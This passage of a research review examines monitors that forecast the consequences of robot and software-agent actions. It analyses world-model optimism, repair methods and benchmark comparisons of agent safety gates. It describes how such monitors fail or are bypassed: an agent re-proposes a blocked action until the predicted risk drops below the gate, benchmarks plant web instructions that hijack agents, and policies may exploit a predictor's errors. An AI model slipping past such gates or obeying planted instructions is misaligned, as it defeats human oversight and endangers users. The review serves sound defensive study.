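A researcher can trim the data and report a result for the people who remain. Petersen and colleagues describe trimming and other common remedies for poor overlap as moving away from the original question towards one that the data can answer. For a monitor, the original question is whether a particular action is safe. Trimming is unsuitable for this question because it removes the unusual actions that the monitor is meant to assess.

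A monitor can handle an uncovered action safely without predicting its outcome. Crump and colleagues point out that recorded characteristics define the group they keep, so anyone can check whether a new person belongs to it. A monitor can test each proposed action in a similar way, use the predictor only for covered actions, and send the rest to a human reviewer. With a suitable test, it would escalate a proposal to delete the live database even if the predictor gave a 0.01% risk of permanent loss. Disagreement among several predictors could also trigger escalation.

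Escalating every uncovered action takes up reviewers' time. If 1% of an agent's steps are uncovered and one in 1,000 of those is harmful, 100,000 steps produce 1,000 escalations, one of them harmful. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row may well approve that one too. Loosening the definition of similarity reduces escalations, but it also lets through more commands that only look familiar. A better way to reduce escalations is to write a rule by hand that exempts actions that cannot do harm in any situation, such as listing storage in an empty region.

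Coverage checks also don't correct for confounding. Suppose a monitor's log consists of the operators' 10,000 deletions of live volumes, all made after the operators had checked that deletion was safe. A coverage check could show that an agent's unchecked deletion is well covered, and the monitor could still forecast far too low a risk.

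## Robot world models that predict success for failing actions

Robotics researchers can try an action, record the outcome, restore the starting scene, and try a different action. The hypothetical company can't do this with its customer database. For example, researchers can put a cup back where it was, repeat the first half of a recorded movement, change the second half, and see whether the cup still reaches its target position. A simulator can restore the scene exactly, and a real arm can restore it approximately.

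Robotics offers the cleanest test of a consequence predictor because researchers can compare its forecasts for two actions with what each action really did. They alter the action by a fixed formula, such as halving the grip, regardless of the scene, so the reason for the action can't confound the results. The main weakness they test for is poor coverage of failures, since robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

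### Actions altered to fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested how world models that generate video respond to actions that should fail. They define optimism as

P(model predicts success | the action really fails).

They started from recordings of successful tasks, such as placing a mango on a rack, and altered the robot's commands in one of six ways:

- Weak grip: halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through the task.
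- Early release: cut the hand commands to 2% while the robot carries the object.
- Carry slip: run the hand's movements ahead of the arm's, so that the hand opens too soon.
- Shaking: add an oscillation to both arms during contact.
- Wrist tilt: turn both wrists by about 46 degrees.
- Overshoot: enlarge the arm's approach movement by 30%.

Some of the models take written instructions instead of motor commands, so for these the researchers described the failure in words, for instance by specifying a grip of only 0.1 newton.

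Each world model generated one clip for the original action and one for the altered action. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, compared the two clips at seven moments near the end. If it rated them the same at four or more of those moments, the benchmark counted the world model as optimistic. These ratings matched those of human annotators in 87.8% of clear cases, but they identified only a third of the optimistic clips from one world model.

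Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations, and nine were optimistic more than half the time. The rates ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, although, judging by the scores, each model was tested on only about 40 altered clips. Training a small version of the model DreamDojo on one robot's demonstrations raised the share of ordinary tasks completed in its clips from 14% to 92%, but it also raised the model's optimism rate from 51.3% to 76.9%. A larger version was optimistic 87.2% of the time before and after the same training.

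The scoring assumes that two matching clips both show success. But before the extra training, the larger DreamDojo's clips showed only 18% of ordinary tasks being completed, so many of its matching pairs probably showed two failures. If so, its score reflects how little its forecasts change with the action more than how often they show success. A good score can also be misleading, because a model whose clips varied at random would get one.

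The benchmark also assumes that every altered action fails, and Yang and colleagues did not execute any of them to check. *World Models Dream of Success* did execute the same six types of alteration, at several strengths and on a different simulated robot, and 1,196 of its 1,680 replays still succeeded. Overshooting caused only 33 failures in 280 replays, yet it was one of the two alterations for which MiraBench's annotators recorded the most optimism, at 73%. The results don't carry over directly between robots, but some of the clips that MiraBench counted as optimistic may have been correct.

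### Executing the altered actions

*World Models Dream of Success* examined four released models from two families. Cosmos Policy predicts future images along with a value, a number that should be higher when the task is going to succeed. Ctrl-World generates video only. The paper's repair method, CureWM, has four steps:

1. Take a successful demonstration and identify its phases, such as approach, grasp, carry and place.
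2. Keep the recorded actions up to a chosen moment, then alter the rest.
3. Execute the altered sequence from the same start and record whether the task succeeds.
4. Add the failed and successful replays to the original training data, and train the released model further without changing its design or objective.

The main test used 484 failed and 1,196 successful replays from LIBERO-Goal, one of four task suites in the LIBERO simulator. The replays were made from demonstrations that the researchers had not altered for training, but most of those demonstrations were in the training data in their original form. Only 53 of the failures came from demonstrations that were not in the training data in any form.

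The researchers counted a value above 0.5 as a forecast of success. In the table, optimism is the share of failed replays that were forecast to succeed, and false alarms are the successful replays that were not. The baseline received the same amount of further training on the original data alone. CureWM's altered replays all came from LIBERO-Goal, so the other suites test whether the repair works on other tasks.

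| Suite | Model | Optimism (%) | False alarms (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Baseline | 79.6 | 31.0 | 0.495 |
| LIBERO-Goal | CureWM | 30.2 | 38.0 | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Baseline | 64.0 | 36.3 | 0.522 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | CureWM | 47.7 | 35.0 | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | Baseline | 53.9 | 57.4 | 0.466 |
| LIBERO-Object | CureWM | 37.4 | 59.4 | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5 | 99.1 | 0.483 |
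| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5 | 99.4 | 0.493 |

The baseline would have been useless as a monitor on LIBERO-Goal, where it would have flagged 20% of the failures and 31% of the successes. Its training data already included failed attempts by a robot policy, which made up 300 of the 2,000 original records. Repeating those records more often in training lowered optimism only to 78.3%.

CureWM would have flagged 70% of the failures and 38% of the successes, which is a real improvement but still far from a usable monitor. If one action in 100 fails, then over 100,000 actions it would catch about 700 of the 1,000 failures and raise about 37,600 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Its 30.2% rate of missed failures also comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9%.

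The gains were limited to certain types of failure. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early release, but stayed at about 0.5 for shaking. For wrist tilt it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false alarm rate nearly doubled to 68%.

The researchers also tested the model on a type of alteration they had left out of its training, which comes closest to the case of an action missing from a log. On one set of failures, optimism about early release fell from 51.6% in the original model to 22.6% in the repaired model, even though the repaired model had trained on no early releases. Optimism about wrist tilt rose from 57.6% to 69.7%. Training on some kinds of failure can therefore leave a predictor just as wrong about another kind, or more so.

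### Low optimism without discrimination

On LIBERO-10, CureWM forecast failure for nearly every replay, including 329 of the 331 that succeeded. It forecast success for only 9 of the 359 that failed, the lowest optimism rate in the table. A low optimism rate alone does not make a monitor useful, since one that blocked every action would score 0%.

A monitor needs to assign higher values to actions that succeed than to actions that fail. AUROC measures this without using a threshold, and on LIBERO-10 it was 0.493, no better than guessing. Lowering the threshold would remove false alarms, but optimism (predicting success for failing actions) would rise by about as much, because the values for successful and failing actions overlap almost completely.

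The low values on LIBERO-10 are probably due to discounting. Training multiplies the target value for a successful run by 0.99 for each remaining step, so a success 69 or more steps away has a target below 0.5. Because LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, the low values may reflect how far away the end is rather than whether the action will work.

Another experiment shows how a developer could be misled. The researchers labelled all the altered replays as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, the resulting model's optimism was 10.3%, lower than CureWM's 16.9%. But it had become gloomy about everything, and its average value for successful actions was only 0.147. On new replays, the researchers measured the gap

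average of V(s, a⁺) − V(s, a⁻),

where V is the predicted value, and a⁺ and a⁻ are a successful and a failing action from the same situation s. The gap was 0.103 for the mislabelled model and 0.282 for CureWM. Assuming that altered actions fail, as MiraBench does, is thus risky in training as well as in testing.

### Failures that share a starting point

An easier way to collect failures is to let a robot policy run and keep the runs that fail. The researchers tried this with 8,000 runs, which produced 238 failures, most of them in two tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number of failures per task, the same successful replays and the same amount of training.

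The gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the policy's own failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. The policy's failures reduced optimism from 79.3% to 66.9%, but they lowered both values almost equally, so the model hardly learned to distinguish failing actions from successful ones.

A short calculation explains why shared starting points might help. Suppose the training data contain a success and a failure from the same situation. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, q, so its log loss on the pair is

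−log q − log(1 − q) ≥ 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39.

A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero, so training pushes the model to use it. This push is weaker when the failures are the policy's own, since the model may be able to recognise them from the situation alone, for instance if the arm is already off course. It is absent when each situation has only one action.

The comparison doesn't prove this is the reason, because the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The test failures also came from the same six alterations as one of the training sets, which gave that set an advantage.

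### Repair on a real arm

The researchers repeated the test with Ctrl-World and a Franka arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They first trained the model on successful demonstrations in the new scene. The arm then executed altered versions of the demonstrations. The model's clips looked like successes for 65 of the 71 verified failures.

They scored each clip by comparing its final image with recordings of how the successful and the failed action really ended, and counted the clip as optimistic if the image was closer to the success. In two evaluations with 15 failures each, a baseline trained further on successes was optimistic in 27 of 30 cases. CureWM was optimistic in 10, and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90.

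Three people who didn't know which model had made each clip also judged the first 15 failures. They saw success in eight of the clips made before the repair and in none of CureWM's, compared with 13 and six by the image measure. The repair therefore seems to reduce false predictions of success, but the image measure overstates how often the models make them. The measure also requires a recording of the real outcome, so a monitor couldn't use it before an action.

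CureWM had 145 training recordings and the baseline only 31, so part of the gain may come from extra data. But after 24 successful altered replays were added to its training data, the baseline still wrongly predicted success in all 15 cases of the first evaluation, which suggests that training on failures contributed to the gain. The improvement on the cup task did not transfer to a task with a small cube, where the model needed failures recorded with the cube.

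### Why weak policies look better than they are

Developers also use world models to estimate how often a robot policy succeeds, which is off-policy evaluation by simulation. Optimism distorts these estimates unevenly. If a policy's true success rate is p, the model's optimism is o and its false alarm rate is f, then

estimated success rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × o.

With o at 30% and f at 5%, the model estimates a success rate of 88.5% for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, but 36.5% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. The error is larger for the weaker policy because it fails more often, which gives the model more failures to misclassify as successes.

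In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that world models predicted success for failing actions in tests of four policies on three two-armed tasks. They gave each world model the actions from 240 simulated runs, and human annotators judged whether the generated clips showed success. Of the 144 runs that had failed, Ctrl-World's clips showed success for 26, and those from DreamTrue, their own model, showed success for 12. Ctrl-World's overestimates were concentrated among policies with low success rates.

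Overall, Ctrl-World overestimated success by 5.42 percentage points and DreamTrue by only 0.42. The second figure understates how often DreamTrue would be wrong as a potential monitor, because its 23 wrong forecasts, 12 of success and 11 of failure, nearly cancel in the average. Part of its advantage over Ctrl-World may come from its other training, which included data from the simulator used in this test.

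DreamTrue repairs a world model without requiring anyone to execute the altered actions. Li and colleagues shifted the end points of recorded arm movements and had the model generate clips of the results. People marked visible defects, such as an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp, in tens of thousands of clips from several models. A second model learned to predict these marks, and its scores guided further training of the world model. Across 160 altered actions, the share of clips with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

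This training removes outcomes that look impossible, but a clip can look possible and still be wrong. The scoring model receives only the video, not the commands given to the robot. If the grip was too weak to hold a cup but the clip shows the cup held firmly, the scoring model cannot detect the mistake.

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) instead compared generated clips with recordings of the same actions from the same starting point. A second network learned to tell the clips from the recordings, and the world model learned to make its clips harder to tell apart from them. Before this training, the world model overrated weaker policies most, as Ctrl-World did again in this study.

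Their most informative test kept the policy fixed and varied the position of a bowl that the robot had to place on a plate. Only some of the positions were within the range covered by the world model's training. Each row of the table gives success rates over 25 runs.

| Task and bowl position | True success (%) | Estimate before repair (%) | Estimate after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, within range | 68 | 60 | 64 |
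| Task 1, outside range | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| Task 2, within range | 84 | 100 | 92 |
| Task 2, outside range | 68 | 88 | 76 |

In the first task, the policy failed every time outside the familiar range, but the unrepaired model predicted success in 36% of runs. The separate classifier that judged whether each clip showed success is also biased upward, and it labelled 24 of 224 failures as successes on real simulator videos. This bias may explain some of the 36%, but not the drop to 4% after the repair, because the classifier stayed the same.

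The training data for this repair included many failures by the robot's own policies. Even without the second network, training on these runs and on clips generated by the model raised AUROC from 0.712 to 0.791. The full method reached 0.849. So policy failures seem more useful here than in the CureWM comparison, perhaps because there were more of them and because the test also used actions chosen by a policy.

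Liu and colleagues also checked whether a policy trained inside a world model learns to exploit the model's mistakes. They replayed the policy's actions in the simulator and scored how well the imagined successes and failures matched the simulator's. With the unrepaired model, the score rose from 63% to 80% over 50 rounds of training, so exploitation was not the main effect in this case. The policy was also becoming more competent, which may have made its outcomes easier to predict.

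### Failed tasks and harmful actions

All these experiments measure whether a robot completes its task, not whether its actions are dangerous. A robot can fail harmlessly by dropping a plastic cup, or complete its task perfectly while swinging a knife past someone's hand. If the task were to free up storage, deleting the live customer database would also count as a success, so a monitor that predicted task success without error would still allow it.

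The robot models also learned mostly from demonstrations recorded because they were successful. A software agent's log keeps failed commands unless someone removes them, so a predictor trained on it might be less optimistic. The log would still lack the kinds of failure the agent had never produced, and the wrist-tilt result suggests that training on other failures may not make up for that gap.

The forecasts are also short. In a simulator test of Ctrl-World, the CureWM researchers scored clips only 16 video frames after the start, and they acknowledge that their short horizon limits which consequences of a failure can be seen. *GroundedDream* used the longest clips. Its repaired model ranked successful actions above failing ones with an AUROC of 0.849 on 12-second tasks, but only 0.665 on a suite of longer tasks with clips of about 26 seconds. If an agent deletes log files that an auditor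 will ask for next year, the harm comes long after either forecast ends.

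## Monitors that predict consequences for software agents

Instead of relying on successful demonstrations, developers of monitors for software agents can relabel logs of ordinary use, have language models invent dangerous runs, or prompt a general language model whose training text already describes many accidents. Rare actions cause a different problem for each approach.

### Where four monitors get their knowledge

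*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for agents that operate a phone, relies the most on ordinary logs. Its trained model takes a screenshot and a proposed action, describes the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. An unsafe label ends the task. A separate check can refuse the user's request before the agent starts.

Most of their phone data come from an existing set of ordinary interactions, which another model labelled from the screen and the action. Recordings of harmful actions are scarce, so they added some general safety texts and a small hand-collected set that includes cases such as unauthorised payments. They also had a language model write ten safe and ten unsafe examples for each of 100 popular apps.

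In one of the unsafe examples, the task is to buy a white T-shirt, the action is a click on the checkout button, and the predicted consequence is that the payment page opens. That forecast is almost certainly right, so the example teaches the model little about consequences, but it does teach a rule against moving towards a payment without permission. Labels like this come from a model's judgment instead of recorded harm, so an operator's hidden precautions can't make a dangerous action look safe. But the labels miss any harm that the labelling model didn't expect.

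SeerGuard raised one agent's score from 0.191 to 0.596 on a measure that combines refusing dangerous tasks with completing harmless ones. The score covers the whole system, including requests refused at the start, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts.

In the main version of SafePred, Chen and colleagues prompt a general model, such as Qwen3-Max, rather than training one on logs. The prompt contains the task, the current screen, up to seven recent steps, the agent's plan, the proposed action and a list of written safety policies. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that can't be undone. It also predicts any policy violations, which a fixed rule converts into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its action and plan.

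With SafePred, an agent based on GPT-4o complied with the safety policies in 99.0% of tasks on the OS-Harm benchmark, up from 87.0%. On WASP, which tests whether instructions planted in web pages can hijack an agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks.

There is less evidence on delayed harm. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent complied 93.2% of the time without a monitor, which appears to mean three violations in 44 tasks. SafePred and a generic safety prompt each prevented all of them, but with the prompt the agent completed only about one task in 44.

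Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model on about 1,500 forecasts that larger models had written for OS-Harm tasks. It learned to reproduce those forecasts, which may differ from what would have happened. They tested it on OS-Harm too, so its good results there are little evidence of how well it would predict the consequences of unfamiliar actions.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses runs invented by language models, which wrote the tasks, played the agent and made up the tools' replies without running any real tool. A reviewing model kept the runs that showed the intended type of risk. GPT-5.5 then cut each run at its key decisions, labelled the part before the cut and summarised what came after. Of the 75,180 resulting examples, 55% are unsafe or potentially unsafe, a far larger share than an ordinary log would contain.

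The monitor trained on these examples, Vanguard, first writes a summary of what it expects to happen, then uses that summary and the run so far to reach a verdict. During training, each summary earns

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to the recorded continuation + λ × usefulness for the verdict,

where usefulness is the average reward of the verdicts based on it. Xiong and colleagues got the best balance at λ = 0.5. Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in 39.7% of cases without a monitor, 23.0% with six other defences on average, and 7.1% with Vanguard. On the one benchmark where they also measured harmless tasks, the agent completed 68.0% of them with or without it.

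Simulation removes the shortage of dangerous examples, but their consequences are a language model's guesses. If the simulator wrongly predicts that deleting a staging volume leaves production untouched, the monitor learns the same mistake. The designers also chose how often things go wrong, so the share of harmful runs in the training data can't be used to estimate real accident rates.

DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up over several steps before the agent breaks a safety rule. DreamGuard converts each step into a list of numbers, which a small network uses to predict the next internal state. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in tests by Lin and colleagues.

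### Results on unfamiliar benchmarks

Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on three benchmarks outside its training data, without changing its thresholds. The table compares it with SafePred and two classifiers that label runs without forecasting. One of these classifiers is Meta's Llama Guard 4, a widely deployed harmful-content detector that the researchers adapted to agents. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of unsafe runs in which the monitor intervened, and the second is the percentage of safe runs it wrongly flagged.

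| Benchmark | DreamGuard | SafePred | AgentDoG-1.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 / 3.7 | 37.0 / 44.4 | 55.6 / 59.3 | 40.7 / 77.8 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 / 29.4 | 33.5 / 5.1 | 76.6 / 19.6 | 67.4 / 6.3 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2 / 13.6 | 37.5 / 1.2 | 25.3 / 1.9 | 16.3 / 0.0 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 / 9.8 | 14.7 / 30.8 | 37.0 / 0.9 | 42.7 / 1.2 |

DreamGuard missed about 4% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark used to calibrate its thresholds, and about a quarter on the other benchmarks. The size of this difference is uncertain because the SafetyDrift figures probably rest on only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. False alarms also increased, reaching 29.4% on AgentDojo. Thresholds calibrated on safe SafetyDrift runs don't limit false alarms when safe runs look different.

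SafePred did much worse here than in its developers' tests, partly because the two papers measured different things. Chen and colleagues checked whether the agent complied after SafePred made it revise its actions, while Lin and colleagues checked whether SafePred flagged the run. Researchers who test a competitor's system can also put that system at a disadvantage.

Forecasting had no consistent advantage in these comparisons. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG-1.5 caught as many unsafe runs as DreamGuard with fewer false alarms. On the other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught far more than either classifier. When Chen and colleagues had monitors label individual recorded steps from WASP, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right 89.4% of the time, but SafePred flagged 4.5% of safe steps, compared with 2.5% for the classifier. The planted instructions in WASP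 cause immediate harm, so forecasting has little room to improve on a classifier there.

Predicting the next state helped DreamGuard mainly by reducing false alarms. When Lin and colleagues removed the prediction and scored the current state instead, the share of unsafe runs caught on ASSE-Security barely changed, from 77.2% to 76.1%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

### When a forecast improves safety

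Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test on Vanguard. Removing Vanguard's summary of the expected future raised the attack success rate, averaged over three benchmarks, from 7.2% to 12.3%. Replacing it with a summary of the true future lowered the rate from 7.2% to 5.2%.

A monitor's safety score can improve while its forecasts get worse. Setting λ to 0.75, which rewards summaries more for their usefulness and less for their accuracy, reduced attack success further, to 3.4%. But the agent then completed only 46.4% of harmless tasks instead of 68.0%, probably because Vanguard was blocking more actions of every kind.

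Zhao and colleagues studied in more detail how forecasts affect safety. They ran four agents in HarnessAudit, which simulates digital office work, and IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks. Each agent worked without forecasts, with forecasts as advice, or with a gate. The same model acted as agent and predictor, prompted in the style of SafePred.

The table gives the main scores out of 100. The safety score measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, resources and information. Safe success is the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed while passing every safety check.

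| Agent | Office safety: no forecast | Advice | Gate | Office completion: no forecast | Gate | Household safe success: no forecast | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

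The gate made all four agents safer at office work, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though two completed noticeably fewer tasks. Only Gemini improved on the household tasks. Advice helped little. The agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of office runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became safe never exceeded 20%.

Gating also increased the number of tokens used, which are the small units of text that a model processes. An office task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and about 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks took 3.2 times as many with the gate.

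Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by deleting the explanation, replacing it with unrelated text or filler, or garbling its key words. With Qwen3.5-27B, unrelated text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist even when the agent does not use the forecast properly.

However, all four tests kept the predictor's original judgment of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block the same actions. The results show that a block can protect without a sensible explanation, but that Qwen needed the explanation to finish its tasks. Gemini scored worse on both safety and completion when the explanation was missing or damaged.

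A fifth test reversed the judgment, so that risky actions passed and safe ones were blocked. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. If most proposed actions are safe, the reversal blocks most of them, and the agent breaks few rules because it does almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the action's real outcome, obtained by running the action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen and GLM scored slightly lower than they had with ordinary forecasts. For those two agents, errors in forecasting the next step don't seem to have been the main problem. A violation can also result from several steps that each look acceptable.

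One household run shows how an agent can get past a gate without trying to deceive it. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this, and the predictor advised switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

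### Recall and the forecast horizon

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recorded runs and asked whether the current action and each of the next few would be risky. The forecasts covered six actions in the office runs and three in the household runs. The low recall mentioned earlier was especially clear when the models didn't have the task-specific policies. Several models' recall fell sharply for actions after the current one. Zhao and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the exact size of the fall is hard to state.

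The fall could come from wrong guesses about what the agent will do rather than from misjudged consequences. To forecast the fourth action's risk, a model must first guess what that action will be. The label for a later step describes only the action taken at that step, so the test might not count delayed harm, such as when an agent deletes a log that someone needs three steps later.

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how many risks it would catch. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained specifically to predict how agents' environments respond, kept fairly steady recall when asked directly about later steps, so this kind of training may help.

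### Consequences that depend on other people

The result of an action can also depend on what others do at the same time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together. They trained language models on recorded human games and asked them to predict the next board.

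Given every player's orders, a model with eight billion parameters got the whole board right 65.1% of the time. Given only one player's orders, it managed 20.8%. In the phases where units move and fight, its accuracy dropped from 30.8% to 1.8%. Someone who knows only their own action has to average over what the others might do:

P(outcome | log, own action) = Σ P(others' actions | log, own action) × P(outcome | log, all actions)

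Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 320,000 examples raised accuracy from 65.1% to 93.8% when the model received every player's orders, but only from 20.8% to 24.4% when it received only one player's. The model learned the rules from the extra games, but it did not learn to predict what its opponents would do.

On Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of future events, missing information reduced accuracy less. The same type of model correctly predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour 65.5% of the time when given all traders' orders and 60.2% when given only one trader's. In most of these cases, that trader had just placed a large order, which could move the price by itself. For a smaller model, seeing the other traders' orders raised accuracy by about one percentage point in such cases, but by about 22 when the trader did nothing. An agent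 that deletes a volume is more like the trader with the large order, while one that changes shared settings as colleagues work is closer to a Diplomacy player.

In Diplomacy, researchers can also directly test predictions about actions that nobody took, because a program that applies the rules can compute what would have happened. Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders, for example with random legal ones, kept the other players' orders, and compared the predicted change to the board with the true one. In the table, F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the model predicted, and 100 is perfect. False changes are cases where the new orders made no difference but the model predicted a change.

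| Model | F1: own orders only | F1: all orders | False changes: own orders only (%) | False changes: all orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the games | 44.3 | 77.3 | 59.6 | 29.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted only | 56.5 | 57.9 | 40.4 | 83.3 |

When the trained model's input included the other players' actions, it did much better, even on actions missing from its log. The rules of Diplomacy apply the same way to unusual and common orders. GPT-6-Sol's F1 barely improved, and it predicted more false changes, partly because its answers vary. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, it predicted the same set of changes every time in only 3 of 17 groups.

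Not knowing the other players' orders also made the models optimistic. A game-playing program planned ten phases of play inside the trained eight-billion-parameter model, which received only the program's own orders. The plans succeeded 82.8% of the time in the model's forecasts, but only 42.2% of the time when Ni and colleagues replayed them in the real game. When the program played the real game directly, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. With a smaller model trained on more games, giving an agent more options to choose from increased the forecast gain but not the real gain.

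### Training on more than one agent's behaviour

A log from one agent may be a poor guide to another, even when both do the same job. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the replies of text environments, including household tasks, simple science experiments and a simulated online shop. They trained on runs by GPT-4o, including its failures.

They then let other agents plan inside these models and replayed the plans in the real environments. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed plans divided by the agent's normal success rate. It was often below 0.7 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, and usually higher for stronger agents. They attribute the difference to the weaker agent taking actions unlike those in the training runs.

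To test this, they trained one model on 4,000 science runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents, so only the variety of agents differed. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Across four agents outside the training mix, the average rose from 0.83 to 0.91. GPT-4o-mini's gain was smaller in absolute terms, with its replayed plans succeeding 10.3% of the time instead of 6.2%. This gain required no additional data, whereas extra expert demonstrations had barely helped the block-pushing models described earlier.

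For the hypothetical company, this suggests training a monitor on logs from several agents and from human operators. These logs would cover more kinds of mistakes, but they might not include any deletion of a live database.

Li and colleagues also used a model to check purchases in the online shop, where an agent can't undo them. The agent simulated each purchase before paying and went ahead only if the model predicted success. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50, perhaps because repeated checks pushed the agent into less familiar behaviour.

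All seven agents did better with the gate than without it, so a learned predictor can prevent irreversible mistakes. But the irreversible action here, checkout, was not rare. It is the normal end of a shopping run, and the training data contained tens of thousands of such runs.

### Can general knowledge fill the gaps?

A language model's training text describes many actions and their consequences, so a monitor built on one may be able to predict the effects of a command that no agent in the log ever ran. This is the best argument against the claim that consequence predictors are weakest on rare actions.

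Some evidence suggests that models can judge the consequences of actions without a trained predictor. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, agents recognised certain dangers without any forecast. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it, and another noted that an anonymous complaint could still reveal who had written it. In the Diplomacy test, GPT-6-Sol, which was not trained on the recorded games, judged untaken actions better than the trained model did when both received only one player's orders.

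Ni and colleagues also measured the benefit of pretraining by training the same small model with and without it. With 20,000 examples, the pretrained version scored an F1 of 43.9% on actions never taken, and the version without pretraining scored 22.1%. With 320,000 examples, the scores were 47.1% and 44.1%. General knowledge from pretraining made up for many missing training examples when the log was small, but neither version became accurate.

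Li and colleagues found that prompted models predicted replies much less accurately for web tools than for household tasks. They compared the best prompted models with a smaller model trained on each environment. In the household tasks, the best prompted model predicted 77% of replies exactly after seeing three examples, and the trained model predicted 99.9%. In a collection of web tools, the prompted models predicted no replies exactly, and the trained model predicted 49%. A monitor rarely needs the exact wording, but the prompted models also scored no higher than 14% on word overlap, compared with 79% for the trained model, because they could not know what a particular tool would return.

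Even the trained models did poorly on the online shop's search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model had learned how the shop worked but lacked facts about what the shop currently sold.

The same division applies to the actions discussed so far. General text can explain how a type of action works, but the outcome often depends on facts about one company's systems on one day:

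| Proposed action | What general knowledge can predict | What depends on local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage volume | The volume disappears and programs that use it fail | Whether it holds live data, where the backups are, and whether the provider can undo the deletion |
| Change the computer's Python version | Programs that rely on the old version may stop working | Which programs on this computer rely on it |
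| Install a new graphics driver | Older software may be incompatible with it | Whether anyone still needs that software |
| Create a public link to a file | Anyone with the link can open the file | Whether the file is confidential |
| Restart a service | It goes offline briefly and loses whatever is only in memory | Whether it keeps unsaved orders in memory |

Xiong and colleagues give the driver example. An agent sets up graphics software with one driver and later plans to install a newer driver for a different task, which would break the earlier set-up. To predict this, a monitor needs a record of what the agent did earlier in the run and information that the versions are incompatible, which documentation may provide.

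A monitor doesn't always need the local facts to make a good decision. Suppose the volume-deletion risks from the earlier example apply, so that data loss has a 1% chance with a backup and a 90% chance without one. If a general model has no information about this volume but expects 80% of live volumes to have a backup, its forecast is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 90% = 18.8%.

On the scale used earlier, that gives a harm score of 188, above the blocking threshold of 50, so the model would stop the deletion of the live database even though no log contained such a deletion. A predictor trained only on twenty harmless test deletions could easily let it through.

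General knowledge therefore helps most with actions that are widely known to be dangerous, but it also causes false alarms. If the monitor can't distinguish live volumes from abandoned test volumes, it will block actions on both. Looking up the local facts would prevent most of these false alarms, and a language model can read them without retraining.

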